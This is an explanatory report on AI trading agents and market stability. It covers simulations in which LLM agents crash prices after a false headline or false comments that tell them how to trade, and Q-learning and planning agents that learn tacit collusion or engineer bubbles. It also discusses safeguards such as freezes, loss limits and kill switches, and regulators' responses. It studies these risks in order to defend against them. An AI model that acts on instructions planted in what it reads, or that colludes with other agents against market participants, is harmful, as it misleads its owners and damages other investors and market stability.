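In the second simulation, every agent also read eight comments in every round. In one version, these were ordinary market remarks that pointed in different directions. In the other, all eight said that the value estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. The researchers ran each setting only three times.

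| Model | Units ordered per $1 of mispricing | Pricing error with agents only, sound information | Orders in the right direction, ordinary comments | Orders in the right direction, false comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.51 | $1.33 | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 | 100% | 42% |

(The first simulation used the Lite version of the Gemini model.)

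With false comments, the pricing error rose as the share of agents in the market grew. In a market of only agents, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders.

After the true value jumps to $120, an agent that believes this figure is 25 per cent too high will value the asset at $96. If the price is still $100, the agent sells when it should buy. When the true value later falls to $90, the same agent values the asset at $72, so selling is correct only until the price falls below $90. This probably explains why many orders were still in the right direction.

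Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, most often traded in the wrong direction. With three models and three runs each, this is only weak evidence that capability offers no protection. When the comments were ordinary, volatility also rose with the agents' share of the market, even though prices were more accurate.

The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how readily models follow instructions in what they read. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a false story that contained no instructions.

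### One false headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena used a more ordinary story, an unsourced report that regulators were investigating a company's accounts. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 300 shares each and showed them market snapshots with and without the headline. With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time, almost always the whole position.

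The models differed more when there was no headline. Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just opened its position, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

The researchers then simulated a one-hour market with agents that made these decisions. The asset was worth $100 throughout. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, with the agents' turns staggered. Value traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. The price impact of each order could rise up to fivefold as the market became more volatile.

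The headline by itself lowered the price by 0.1 per cent. With 100 DeepSeek agents it caused a fall of at least 5 per cent in 2 per cent of runs, with 150 agents in 30 per cent, and with 200 in 92 per cent. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed whichever model they used. The researchers also tried two large sales that had nothing to do with the agents. The bigger one was designed to cause a fall about as large as the flash crash of 2010. The table gives the average deepest fall over 50 runs:

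| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 DeepSeek agents | 400 Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

Luna agents could start a crash but did not deepen one, because they ignored price changes. DeepSeek agents sold when prices fell and nearly doubled the 2010-sized crash. With 800 DeepSeek agents, the fall reached 23.7 per cent. Gemini agents did some buying as prices fell but still made the fall worse overall.

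The speed of selling explains much of this. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second. Value traders buy 200 shares a second once the price is $2.50 too low, which is close to the simulated fall of 2.6 per cent. The 400 agents also owned 120,000 shares in total, and about 93 per cent of them saw the headline. If all of those agents sold within four minutes, they would sell about 470 shares a second and lower the price by nearly $6. The rest of the 9.6 per cent fall probably came from the agents selling in blocks of 300 while liquidity was thinning. When the researchers kept liquidity constant, the headline caused no crashes with 200 agents.

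They also tested whether making the agents less alike would help:

| Version, DeepSeek agents unless stated | Headline runs that crashed, 200 agents | Headline runs that crashed, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% |
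| Each agent decides every one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing models made almost no difference after the headline, since all three sold on it. It reduced the fall in the 2010-sized crash from 17.3 to 12.8 per cent, because a third of the agents were Luna agents. Varying the agents' decision times helped most after the headline, but 600 agents on varied schedules still crashed the market in 97 per cent of runs. Faster agents were more dangerous, and the 2010-sized crash deepened to 35.9 per cent when DeepSeek agents decided every minute.

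Believing true news also caused harm. When the asset's value really fell by 8 per cent, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value. Wang and Saxena's agents sold everything at once because they had no estimate of the value to trade towards, unlike the agents in the first simulation by Ross and colleagues. Agents that correctly judge news to be bad can therefore still cause a crash if they don't judge when the price has fallen too far.

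### How much the crash results prove

The 2010-sized crash with 400 DeepSeek agents is the most reliable of these results. The researchers had only nine answers for each market state, so they redrew those answers at random to see how much the results changed. This crash stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent in most redraws. But for 800 Gemini agents and the smaller sale, the share of runs that crashed ranged from none to all. In another check, Luna made over 10,000 live decisions while the agents' own sales moved the price, and the market crashed as often as before.

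The value of the agents' holdings is a better guide to real markets than the number of agents needed. Wang and Saxena find that 1,500 agents are enough in a market five times deeper, and note that this is about 1 per cent of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one share, while Robinhood's agentic accounts contain an average of about $1,700. The 1,500 agents would need $45 million in that share, nearly a fifth of all the money in those accounts.

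### Agents that follow their instructions at a loss

The owner's instructions can matter as much as the news. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated share market with an order book and gave copies of GPT-4o different roles, such as value investor, trend-follower or market maker. The agents kept to their roles even when this lost them money, and tried to maximise profit only if their instructions told them to.

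The share was worth $28, because it paid an average dividend of $1.40 and the interest rate was 5 per cent. When trading began at $14, the price rose towards $28 within 15 rounds. When trading began at $56, the price stayed far too high, and many agents still valued the share well above $28. Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents were better at correcting prices that were too low than prices that were too high. This may be partly because two of the eight agents were told to be optimistic and none were told to be pessimistic.

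A later version let agents send messages. Two agents promoted the share, and the price rose from $28 to $30.80 before falling back. The value investors sold near the top, which helped limit the rise. Four of the nine agents had instructions to follow the crowd, so the experiment shows how such agents affect the price but not how often owners would create them.

In Wang and Saxena's experiment, fewer agents sold on the headline when their instructions included a one-sentence description of the investor, because those told to hold for the long term or look for value often kept their shares. But those told to follow trends sold as prices fell. With these descriptions, 400 Luna agents deepened the 2010-sized crash from 9.2 to 12.7 per cent, although they had not affected it with the original instructions.

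### Market makers that leave and agents that learn

Market makers in these markets don't decide whether to stop trading when they lose money. Ross and colleagues fix the spread, and Wang and Saxena reduce liquidity by formula. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of what happens when market makers can leave. They stay while the spread they earn covers their losses to trend-followers, and all leave at once when there are too many trend-followers. In one example, they leave when the trend-followers' capital rises above 0.51 in the model's units, but return only after it falls below 0.21. A simulation that ends soon after a crash could miss this delay in their return.

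The model also shows why volatility can be a poor warning. A market where traders follow the last price move can be as volatile as one where they trade against it. But if the traders' effect on the price is as large as the typical effect of news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second. An evaluator should therefore count how often one price move follows another in the same direction. If the traders' effect is a fifth as large as that of news, about 670 periods are enough to tell the two markets apart with at most a 5 per cent chance of error.

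When Aldridge's traders learn from their profits, either nearly all of them join the trend or nearly all stay out, depending on how many followed it at the start. None learns to trade against it, because the model gives them no outside price to trade towards. This result is theoretical, and hourly cryptocurrency prices in a related study showed no overall tendency to follow the last move.

AI agents may also adapt differently from people. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewed their returns every ten trading days and could change their trading style, but their choices only partly matched what behavioural finance predicts for people. An evaluator who uses language models to represent human traders may therefore misjudge who will buy in a crash.

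The models in all these experiments are also less capable than the best available in late 2026, and newer ones may be better at questioning a headline. Xia and colleagues recommend using simulated markets to generate hypotheses about stress, because the collective behaviour of many agents is hard to predict. No study that Ren and colleagues reviewed had measured herding among agents trading in live markets, so there is little evidence from real trading to check the simulations against.

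### How to run the test

The test should take place only in a simulation, because spreading false news in a real market is illegal. An evaluator could run it in five steps:

1. Copy the agents as their owners use them, with the same instructions, memories, data sources, holdings and decision times. Agents that all start with the same cash and shares may run out of either at the same moment, which makes them look more alike than they are.
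2. Write new reports, some false and some true, with good and bad news of different sizes. Models may recognise old hoaxes. When Gemini saw the false report of explosions at the White House from 2013, it sold only 28 per cent of the time and usually recognised the hoax. After a small change to the wording, it sold 96 per cent of the time.
3. Show each report to each agent separately, at different prices and with the agent's position in profit or at a loss. Repeat this at least 30 times. If an agent sells nine times out of nine, its true rate of selling could still be as low as 72 per cent. Thirty out of thirty would raise that lower limit to about 90 per cent.
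4. Put the agents into a simulated market and gradually increase their share of trading. Run each market with and without them, using the same random events, so that any difference comes from the agents. Include market makers that can leave.
5. Publish a correction partway through, and continue until prices and liquidity have settled.

An evaluator can find out which information an agent uses by changing one input at a time. Lopez-Lira varied the price from a tenth of the share's value to three and a half times its value, and recorded the price at which each type of agent switched from buying to selling.

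### Which results should worry the tester

The clearest warning is a pricing error that grows as agents take a larger share of the market. In the two simulations by Ross and colleagues, adding agents reduced the error when the information was sound and increased it when the comments were false. A growing error is most serious if it appears at a share that agents already have or could reach within a year.

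Another bad sign is agents selling as much after a 10 per cent fall as they would have before it. Such agents have no price at which they stop selling, so even true news can push the price too low. An evaluator can check for this in the agents' individual decisions before building a market.

The tester should then estimate roughly how many dollars the price would fall by dividing the number of shares the agents would sell each minute by the number that other traders would buy each minute for every dollar the price falls. If the estimate is at least 5 per cent of the price, the full simulation is worth running. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that the true fall could be well above this estimate when liquidity thins.

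A price that recovers soon after the correction of the false news is less worrying than one that stays low, provided market makers have also returned. Low trading volume during the test is not reassuring, because prices can fall without trades.

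## Check whether the agents have learned to hold back or to trade together

Trading can shrink even among agents that have a reason to trade. An agent that knows a share is too cheap may buy only a little, because it has learned that small orders earn more in the long run. If all the informed agents do this, they can earn more than they would by competing, even without an agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion. Agents may also learn to buy heavily together, which makes a market busier and more fragile, so anyone checking a market should look for both patterns.

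Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation it can recognise. After each action, it updates one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience and ρ is the weight on future profits. The program usually takes the action with the highest score, but sometimes chooses one at random. It chooses at random less often as time goes on.

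### What informed traders gain by holding back

In a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985, one trader knows what an asset is worth and trades alongside noise traders. A market maker sees only the total of their orders. A large net purchase may mean that the informed trader has good news, so the market maker raises the price in proportion:

price = usual value + λ × net purchases

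Each share the informed trader buys makes all its shares more expensive, so it stops buying when the price is about halfway to the true value.

Competition between informed traders pushes the price further. Suppose that two of them know that an asset usually worth $100 will pay $112, that λ is one cent per share, and that the noise traders' orders cancel out:

| What the two traders do | Shares each buys | Price | Profit each |
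|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 400 | $108 | $1,600 |
| Hold back, as a cartel would | 300 | $106 | $1,800 |
| One holds back, the other does not | 300 and 450 | $107.50 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

The two agents buy a quarter fewer shares when they both hold back, and each earns 12.5 per cent more. But either could earn still more for one period by buying more while the other holds back.

### Restraint through punishment

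In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders in a similar model with Q-learning programs. In the main version, two programs trade a new asset each period. They know its value and remember the last asset's value and price, but cannot see each other's orders. The market also has investors who ignore news and buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above. The market maker learns from past data how to set prices.

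When there were many of these investors and little noise trading, the programs earned about 10 per cent more than they would have by competing. This was three quarters of the extra profit a cartel would have made.

The programs learned restraint in stages. At first, large orders earned high scores because the other program was still trading at random. Once both placed large orders, profits and those scores fell. Small orders eventually scored higher in periods that followed a moderate price move. They also kept the next price move moderate, so the programs kept placing them. After a strong price move, large orders still scored higher, so both programs placed them for a while. This had the effect of punishing any program that had abandoned small orders, although neither had any concept of punishment.

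To test this, the researchers disturbed markets in which the programs had finished learning. When an unexpected noise order moved the price very slightly, the programs did not react. After larger disturbances, both traded more aggressively in the next period, and the increase was about the same regardless of the disturbance's size. The researchers also forced one program to place a larger order. That program gained at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the programs could no longer see the last price, the extra profit disappeared.

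Punishment works only if traders can infer from prices what the others did. Heavy noise trading hides the others' orders. Prices also reveal little when few investors ignore news, because the market maker then concentrates on working out the asset's value. Informed traders then have to trade so cautiously to protect their information that noise dominates the price.

### Restraint through bad luck

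The programs still held back in those conditions, but for a different reason. They could go on underestimating what large orders earn, whereas they corrected overestimates. Suppose that a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 8. If a run of bad luck lowers the large order's score to 5, the program switches to small orders and rarely tries a large one again, so the score can stay too low. If a run of good luck raises the score to 15, the program keeps placing large orders until the score returns to about 10.

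The results of large orders depend more on luck, so the programs tend to abandon them, and if both do, both profit. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". When they forced one program to trade more, the other did not respond.

More noise weakens restraint that depends on punishment and strengthens restraint that comes from bad luck, so extra profits were lowest at moderate noise levels. Both kinds of restraint lowered liquidity and made prices less accurate. The researchers measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of informed orders by the variance of noise orders. In the example above, cutting informed purchases from 800 shares to 600 would lower this measure by about 44 per cent.

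### Agents that plan a bubble

These programs react to the last period but do not plan ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same researchers gave trading agents the ability to plan. The market included trend-followers and arbitrageurs whose capacity to bet against a mispriced asset was limited.

Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110. The planning agents buy together until the price reaches $115, trend-followers push it to $120, and the planning agents sell to the trend-followers before the price falls back to $110. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports this kind of pattern in the simulations and notes that the simpler Q-learning programs behaved differently.

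Such a plan is hard to sustain because each agent would do better to sell before the others once the bubble is large. Also, if an agent refuses to take part and no large bubble forms, the others have little opportunity to punish it. The planning agents still learned to coordinate without communicating, using more elaborate versions of the price-based punishment described above. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles or pushed prices too low, and then profited from the reversal.

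This threatens stability more than restraint does, and a supervisor who watched only for falling volume would miss it. The danger depends on how much money follows trends and how much could bet against a bubble. Language-model agents could add to the trend-following money if their owners tell them to follow trends.

### Fund investors that learn to run

Learned caution can also lead agents to sell. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, studied AI investors who decide whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. The European Central Bank published the study in May 2026 as Working Paper 3225. Investors who leave early receive the full current value of their shares. The fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay them, and those who stay bear the cost. For each dollar invested, someone who stays receives

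(N − W × (1 + k)) / (N − W) × final return

where N is the number of investors, W is the number who leave, and k is the value of the extra assets the fund must sell for each dollar it pays out. Suppose that there are 100 investors, k is 0.25 and the final return is 1.2. Staying pays $1.20 if nobody leaves but only 75 cents if 60 investors do, while leaving pays $1. As in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, the best choice depends on what the others do.

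In theory, all investors should leave when the fund's prospects are poor and stay when they are good. In between, either outcome is possible. The Q-learning investors all switched from leaving to staying at one sharp threshold. The language-model investors had identical prompts but formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed.

The researchers then added a risk of default that should not have changed anyone's decision, because it left the average return the same. The language models behaved much as before. But the Q-learning investors left far too often, sometimes all together when, in theory, they should have stayed. After a few large losses from staying, they rarely tried it again.

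The same bias led the trading programs to abandon large orders. It makes a market quieter if placing a big order is the choice that occasionally brings large losses, but it can cause a run if that choice is holding on to an investment. A checker should therefore identify which of the agents' choices carries the rare, large losses.

In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), one of the researchers called language models safer for financial stability, though less predictable. That fits the default-risk results, but mixed beliefs do not reliably protect against a run. When the investors received slightly different private signals about the fund's prospects, the language models largely agreed on when to leave. In other simulations, language-model agents also sold together after reading one false headline.

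### When many agents learn at once

Prices can be inaccurate even when agents are not holding back. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, ruled out tacit collusion by giving their agents only information that did not depend on past trades. The agents used neural networks instead of tables of scores, and traded in a market model fitted to data on ten US shares.

The agents found broadly the right strategy and made the market more efficient and liquid. But when there were many of them, their random experiments added noise to prices, which made it harder for each agent to learn which trades worked. Profits, price accuracy and liquidity were then lower than they would have been with fully rational traders. As competition increased, the agents also expanded their positions too much rather than holding back. High profits would therefore help a supervisor distinguish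 restraint from poor learning.

### Whether real agents would behave this way

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the paper by Dou and colleagues rules out agreement and intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion as behaviour in which traders earn more than they would in competition, and each could gain briefly at the others' expense by deviating. The choice of word matters for the law, but it doesn't change how inaccurate prices are.

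A more practical objection is that training takes too long. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second during normal US trading hours, that would take from three years to more than 8,000. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. This removes the delay, but an agent that learned restraint against simulated rivals may not keep it against real ones.

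The simulated market is also very simple, with two informed traders and assets that expire after one period. Goldstein argues that AI experiments are more reliable than experiments on people because algorithms cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That doesn't help if the real market rewards them differently. Evidence from other settings is more useful. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) finds that learning bidders kept their earnings above competitive levels, particularly when the power network was congested, but presents this as a warning rather than a firm conclusion.

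It is less clear whether separately built agents would learn the same restraint. Dou and colleagues found it across a wide range of learning settings and also tried programs that learned at different speeds, but all the programs were Q-learners. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they wrote that restraint caused by learning errors is more likely when traders build on the same underlying models and nobody seeks an advantage from a better algorithm. Dependence on a few model providers could therefore make this kind of restraint more likely, even though it did little to deepen market-wide sell-offs in Kohli's simulation.

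Rivals can break restraint, but how easily depends on its cause. In the example with two traders, a trader that abandons restraint raises its profit for one period by 12.5 per cent. By the same calculation, one of nine traders sharing the cartel's purchases could nearly triple its profit. In the simulations, restraint weakened as the number of programs rose to nine, although in markets with little noise this began only at about four. If restraint comes from bad luck, a newcomer with a better algorithm faces no punishment and can keep taking profits from the others. Restraint is therefore most plausible where only a few firms have the relevant information and new ones cannot easily get it.

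### Data that distinguish restraint from shared beliefs

Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot easily look for these effects in real markets. A supervisor could require firms to label their orders and keep a copy of each agent for testing. The supervisor could then compare three explanations for low trading volume:

| Evidence | Shared beliefs | Restraint through punishment | Restraint through bad luck |
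|---|---|---|---|
| Price after informed traders get news | Moves all the way, with little trade | Moves part of the way | Moves part of the way |
| Informed traders' profits | Close to zero | Higher than in competition | Higher than in competition |
| Trading after a price jump unrelated to news | Little change | More aggressive for a period or two | Little change |
| Effect of making one agent trade more, in a simulation | It gains nothing | It gains once, then all earn less | It gains, and the others do not react |

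Checking the first two rows requires only trading records and the asset's later value. When agents share beliefs, quotes adjust too fast for anyone to profit. Profits alone don't prove that agents are holding back, since an agent may have better information than everyone else.

For the third row, a supervisor needs price jumps with a known, harmless cause, such as a large index fund adjusting its holdings. Many traders become more active after any big price move, but agents carrying out a punishment ignore small jumps and react about equally to all larger ones. The most direct test is to force one agent to trade more, as in the last row. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) describes such experiments as a natural way to study how learning algorithms keep profits high.

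None of these tests can show whether the firms' staff secretly agreed to hold back. For that, an investigator would need the staff's messages and the instructions they gave the agents. To look for a planned bubble, the supervisor should compare each agent's orders with that agent's recorded estimate of the asset's value. If several large agents keep buying at prices above their own estimates and then sell to trend-followers, the supervisor has good reason to investigate.

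## Choose safeguards that fit the kind of failure

A trading pause can interrupt a rush to sell, but it cannot help a market where agents have learned to keep their orders small. A supervisor therefore has to identify the failure before choosing a remedy:

| Failure | Safeguards that fit | Safeguards that do little or cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume vanishes | None if only bets have stopped; market makers with a duty to quote if hedgers have left | Trading pauses, caps on agents' trading |
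| Nearly all orders are on one side | Staged orders, a cap on agents' trading in stress | More model providers |
| Sales trigger more sales | Varied settings for volatility targets, staged orders for loss limits | Loss limits that sell everything at a trigger price |
| Agents share an error | A second source for news, an automatic freeze outside the model, a mix of providers if only one is at fault | A pause that reacts only to sudden falls |
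| Agents have learned restraint | Easy entry for new traders, possibly a mix of models | Caps and staged orders, which keep orders small |

Researchers have tested safeguards against one-sided orders, sales that trigger more sales, and shared errors, but only in simulations. The safeguards suggested for lost trading volume and for agents that learn restraint are based on theory.

### Spreading out automatic sales

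Kohli tested six safeguards on simulated agents that held 5 per cent of the market. Each run with a safeguard had the same underlying price changes, clients and opinions as a run without it, so any difference came from the safeguard.

Three of the six act on how agents trade. Staged orders spread each trade over several days. Varied settings give agents different volatility targets, loss thresholds and periods for measuring volatility. A participation cap limits the agents to 10 per cent of a day's volume once their combined orders exceed 20 per cent. The other three act on the agents' opinions:

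| Safeguard | Change in tail losses |
|---|---|
| Orders staged over five days | −24% |
| Orders staged over ten days | −36% |
| Varied risk settings | −52% |
| Participation cap | −35% |
| Five-day staging, varied settings and cap together | −63% |
| Ten equal model providers | about 0 |
| Opinions that depend more on the client | up to +6% |
| Random noise added to each agent's opinions | up to +12% |

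Noise backfired because the agents traded on it. At the highest noise level, they replaced their whole portfolios about eleven times a year instead of once, and their clients lost the equivalent of 2.3 per cent a year.

The cap works best as a backup to the other two measures. It restricted trading on about 15 per cent of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1 per cent when combined with them, because they had already spread out the sales. A much tighter cap used alone cut tail losses by 59 per cent, but restricted trading on more than half of all days.

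The right safeguard also depends on the rule that makes agents sell. When every agent had a volatility target, varied settings cut tail losses by 65 per cent and staged orders by only 19 per cent. Such agents respond mostly to the market's own volatility, which slower trading cannot change. When every agent had a loss limit, staged orders cut tail losses by 34 per cent, while varied settings had no clear effect. An agent that reaches its loss limit sells half its portfolio at once, so slowing the sale helps. Varied settings add little because clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reach their limits at different times.

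The combination lowered tail losses by 59 to 70 per cent under fourteen alternative assumptions, with no measurable cost to clients. In the replay of the 2020 crash, it reduced the extra fall from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, give or take 2.6. But nobody in Kohli's market tries to profit from predicting the agents' trades. If agents always spread a sale over five days, other traders can see the first day's selling and sell ahead of the rest, as some did to the portfolio insurers in 1987. Varying the schedule as well as the risk settings would make this harder.

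Staged sales also have to be slow enough for buyers to keep up. When Wang and Saxena split each agent's sale into four orders within one four-minute decision cycle, the false headline no longer crashed a market with 200 agents, but a market with 400 agents still crashed every time.

### Stopping the agent from outside the model

A hard limit outside the model is a rule that the broker's software enforces whatever the model decides. It uses prices and positions, so a false headline cannot override it. Wang and Saxena tested two such rules. An automatic freeze blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually large price fall within one minute. The threshold is three times the typical one-minute move on a calm day. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent of the value of a full position.

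They also tested a rule that an agent may act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Safeguard | False headline | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| US single-stock pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
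| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Market without agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |

Together, the freeze and loss limit prevented the crash caused by the headline and the extra damage in the 2010-sized crash. Requiring a second source worked only against false news, and only if nearly all agents did it. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88 per cent of runs. A second outlet may also repeat a false story by copying the first.

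The effect of a loss limit depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. Under Wang and Saxena's limit, the agent keeps its shares. When they replaced it with a stop-loss, which sells the position at the same 3 per cent threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds. The freeze did not help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

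In the simulation, clients did better with a loss limit that left them holding a falling share, even when the bad news was true, though a broker may hesitate to offer one. When the share's value really fell by 8 per cent, agents without controls sold so heavily that their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who had held on. With the freeze and loss limit, the price finished within 0.1 per cent of its new value. But the value fell only once in that test. If a company is heading for bankruptcy, a halted agent will keep holding its shares as they fall unless a person steps in.

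The freeze also stops the agents from trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the agents' own orders sometimes moved the price enough to trigger it. Raising the threshold to five times the typical move reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. More seriously, the simulated market always had value traders, who could keep buying while the agents were frozen. In a market made up almost entirely of agents, a freeze would stop the buyers too.

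Regulators already require similar controls for older algorithms. US brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and algorithmic traders in the EU must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Wang and Saxena found that none of 15 published designs for language-model trading agents describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Most of the designs are research prototypes, and a broker's own controls would still apply to any orders they placed. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked kill switches to shut AI models down at once or procedures for reporting failures.

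### Why the exchange pause missed the crash

US exchanges already pause trading in single shares under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's version, a share cannot trade more than 5 per cent away from its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. None of the 300 runs with the false headline triggered the pause.

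The agents sold over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Suppose a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. Its average over the last five minutes is then $96.80, and the lower boundary is 5 per cent below that, at $91.96, so the share has lost 8 per cent without reaching the boundary. If it had dropped $8 in a few seconds, the average would still have been close to $100, and the boundary at about $95 would have stopped the fall.

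The pause did start about twice per run in the 2010-sized crash and reduced the damage, so it suits sudden falls better than gradual ones. An exchange could add a second boundary based on the price half an hour earlier, which would catch a slower fall but also stop more trading after real news.

### What pauses and quoting duties cost

A trading pause can hasten the selling it is meant to prevent, as the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994. If traders expect trading to stop once a share is down 5 per cent, anyone who needs to sell has a reason to do so at 4 per cent. China provided an example in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall in its main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On the rule's fourth day, the index's fall reached 7 per cent almost immediately after trading resumed from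 the first pause. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

Agents could learn to sell early in the same way. Wang and Saxena's agents didn't know about the freeze, so the simulation doesn't show whether agents that had learned its threshold would rush to sell before the freeze began. An evaluator should tell the agents about any planned pause before testing the pause.

A duty to quote addresses a different problem, the withdrawal of market makers, and how much it helps depends on its terms. After the 2010 crash, US regulators banned the placeholder quotes that had let shares trade for a cent, and required market makers in large companies' shares to quote within 8 per cent of the best price for most of the day. If a share trades at $20, a bid for a few shares at $18.40 meets that requirement but would hardly slow a crash. A stronger duty would set a minimum size as well as a maximum spread,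 because depth collapsed in the Treasury market in October 2014 while spreads barely moved.

Stronger duties cost market makers more. A market maker that has to buy during a crash will lose money on some days, and will either charge wider spreads on other days or leave the business. An exchange can compensate it with lower fees. Glosten and Milgrom's work suggests that some protection from competition could also serve as compensation in a market that informed traders have shut down. Neither Kohli's simulation nor Wang and Saxena's tested such a duty.

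### Whether to require more model providers

People most often suggest adding providers as a remedy for similar agents, but it has the weakest test results. It left tail losses unchanged in Kohli's simulation, and mixing three models did not prevent the main crash that Wang and Saxena report. Kohli argues that adding providers would reduce crowding in individual shares, but in the simulation it reduced crowding by only about 5 per cent among agents with strong opinions and had no clear effect among the others. Making opinions depend more on the client reduced crowding by 15 per cent in the first group and 10 per cent in the second.

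A mix of providers limits the damage when one makes a mistake, because fewer agents share that mistake. It might also weaken learned restraint, if Dou and colleagues are right that traders who build on the same models are more likely to make the same learning errors.

The main objection is that some firms would have to use a worse model. In the simulations by Ross and colleagues, the agents that traded most strongly on mispricing also kept prices closest to the true value, so replacing some of them with less responsive agents could make prices less accurate on ordinary days. Each firm also has a reason to choose the best model available, because it keeps the extra profit while the harm from similarity is spread across the whole market. Kohli cites work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that everyone can end up worse off when all firms adopt the same algorithm, even if it is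 more accurate than any alternative. Firms are therefore unlikely to diversify on their own. Varying the risk settings would be a much smaller change for them, since every client could still have a risk limit and every firm could keep its preferred model.

### What authorities had done by December 2026

The Bank of England has been the most outspoken. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify shocks. That October, Jonathan Hall, an external committee member, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to Les Commons's news report *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

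In January 2026 MPs criticised a "wait-and-see approach", Computer Weekly reported. The Bank's deputy governor rejected the criticism in an April letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Breeden repeated that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but said the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. She also announced simulations with foreign authorities to find out when trading agents herd.

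Those simulations are part of *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents manage portfolios in an artificial market. According to a BIS outline, the researchers want to identify what makes the agents act alike, compare them with simpler rule-based programs and test interventions. The project was still under way in November.

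In her 30 June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for the simulations to explore and did not propose a rule. She also said it was unrealistic to expect a person to check everything an agent does. A market-wide switch would have the same drawbacks as other pauses, but on a larger scale, because it would also stop people who wanted to buy.

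Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech titled *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. This doesn't contradict what he told MPs in 2025, because he was describing the risk at that time. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* covered a similar warning about collusion and volatility that he gave in May 2024.

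Two weeks after Hall's speech, the committee wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited, and wanted safeguards to grow as agents gained authority. In an October survey of UK financial firms, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, but only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. The survey covered all uses of agents, so the figure for trading could be higher or lower.

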